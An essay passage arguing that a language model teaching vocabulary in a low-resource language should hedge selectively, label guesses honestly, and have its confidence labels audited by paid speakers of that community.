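People who dislike hedging have a good case, but mainly against the uniform hedging that chatbots often do. If a model attaches "I may be wrong about this" to all ten words, the learner has ten sentences to skip, and Kim and colleagues found that hedges can also put users off. If it hedges only where needed, four words in the ten-word lesson get no caveat, three get a shared heading, and three get one sentence between them, so the reply is barely longer than a plain list.

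Yona and colleagues (2026) take a position between teaching only what is certain and teaching everything with confidence. They argue that people can trust a model with imperfect knowledge if its wording honestly reflects how sure it is. Such a model would teach all ten words, including an average of 3.5 false ones, but it would label 2.4 of those "guess" and 0.9 "probable", and present only 0.2 as known.

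This aim seems right for most users, who sometimes find out whether an answer labelled "guess" or "known" was correct and adjust their trust to match. The learner never finds out, so someone else has to check a sample of the labels for her and publish the result. The people who can do that belong to the language community, so a developer who wants learners to trust the labels needs that community's agreement and should expect to pay its speakers for their time.
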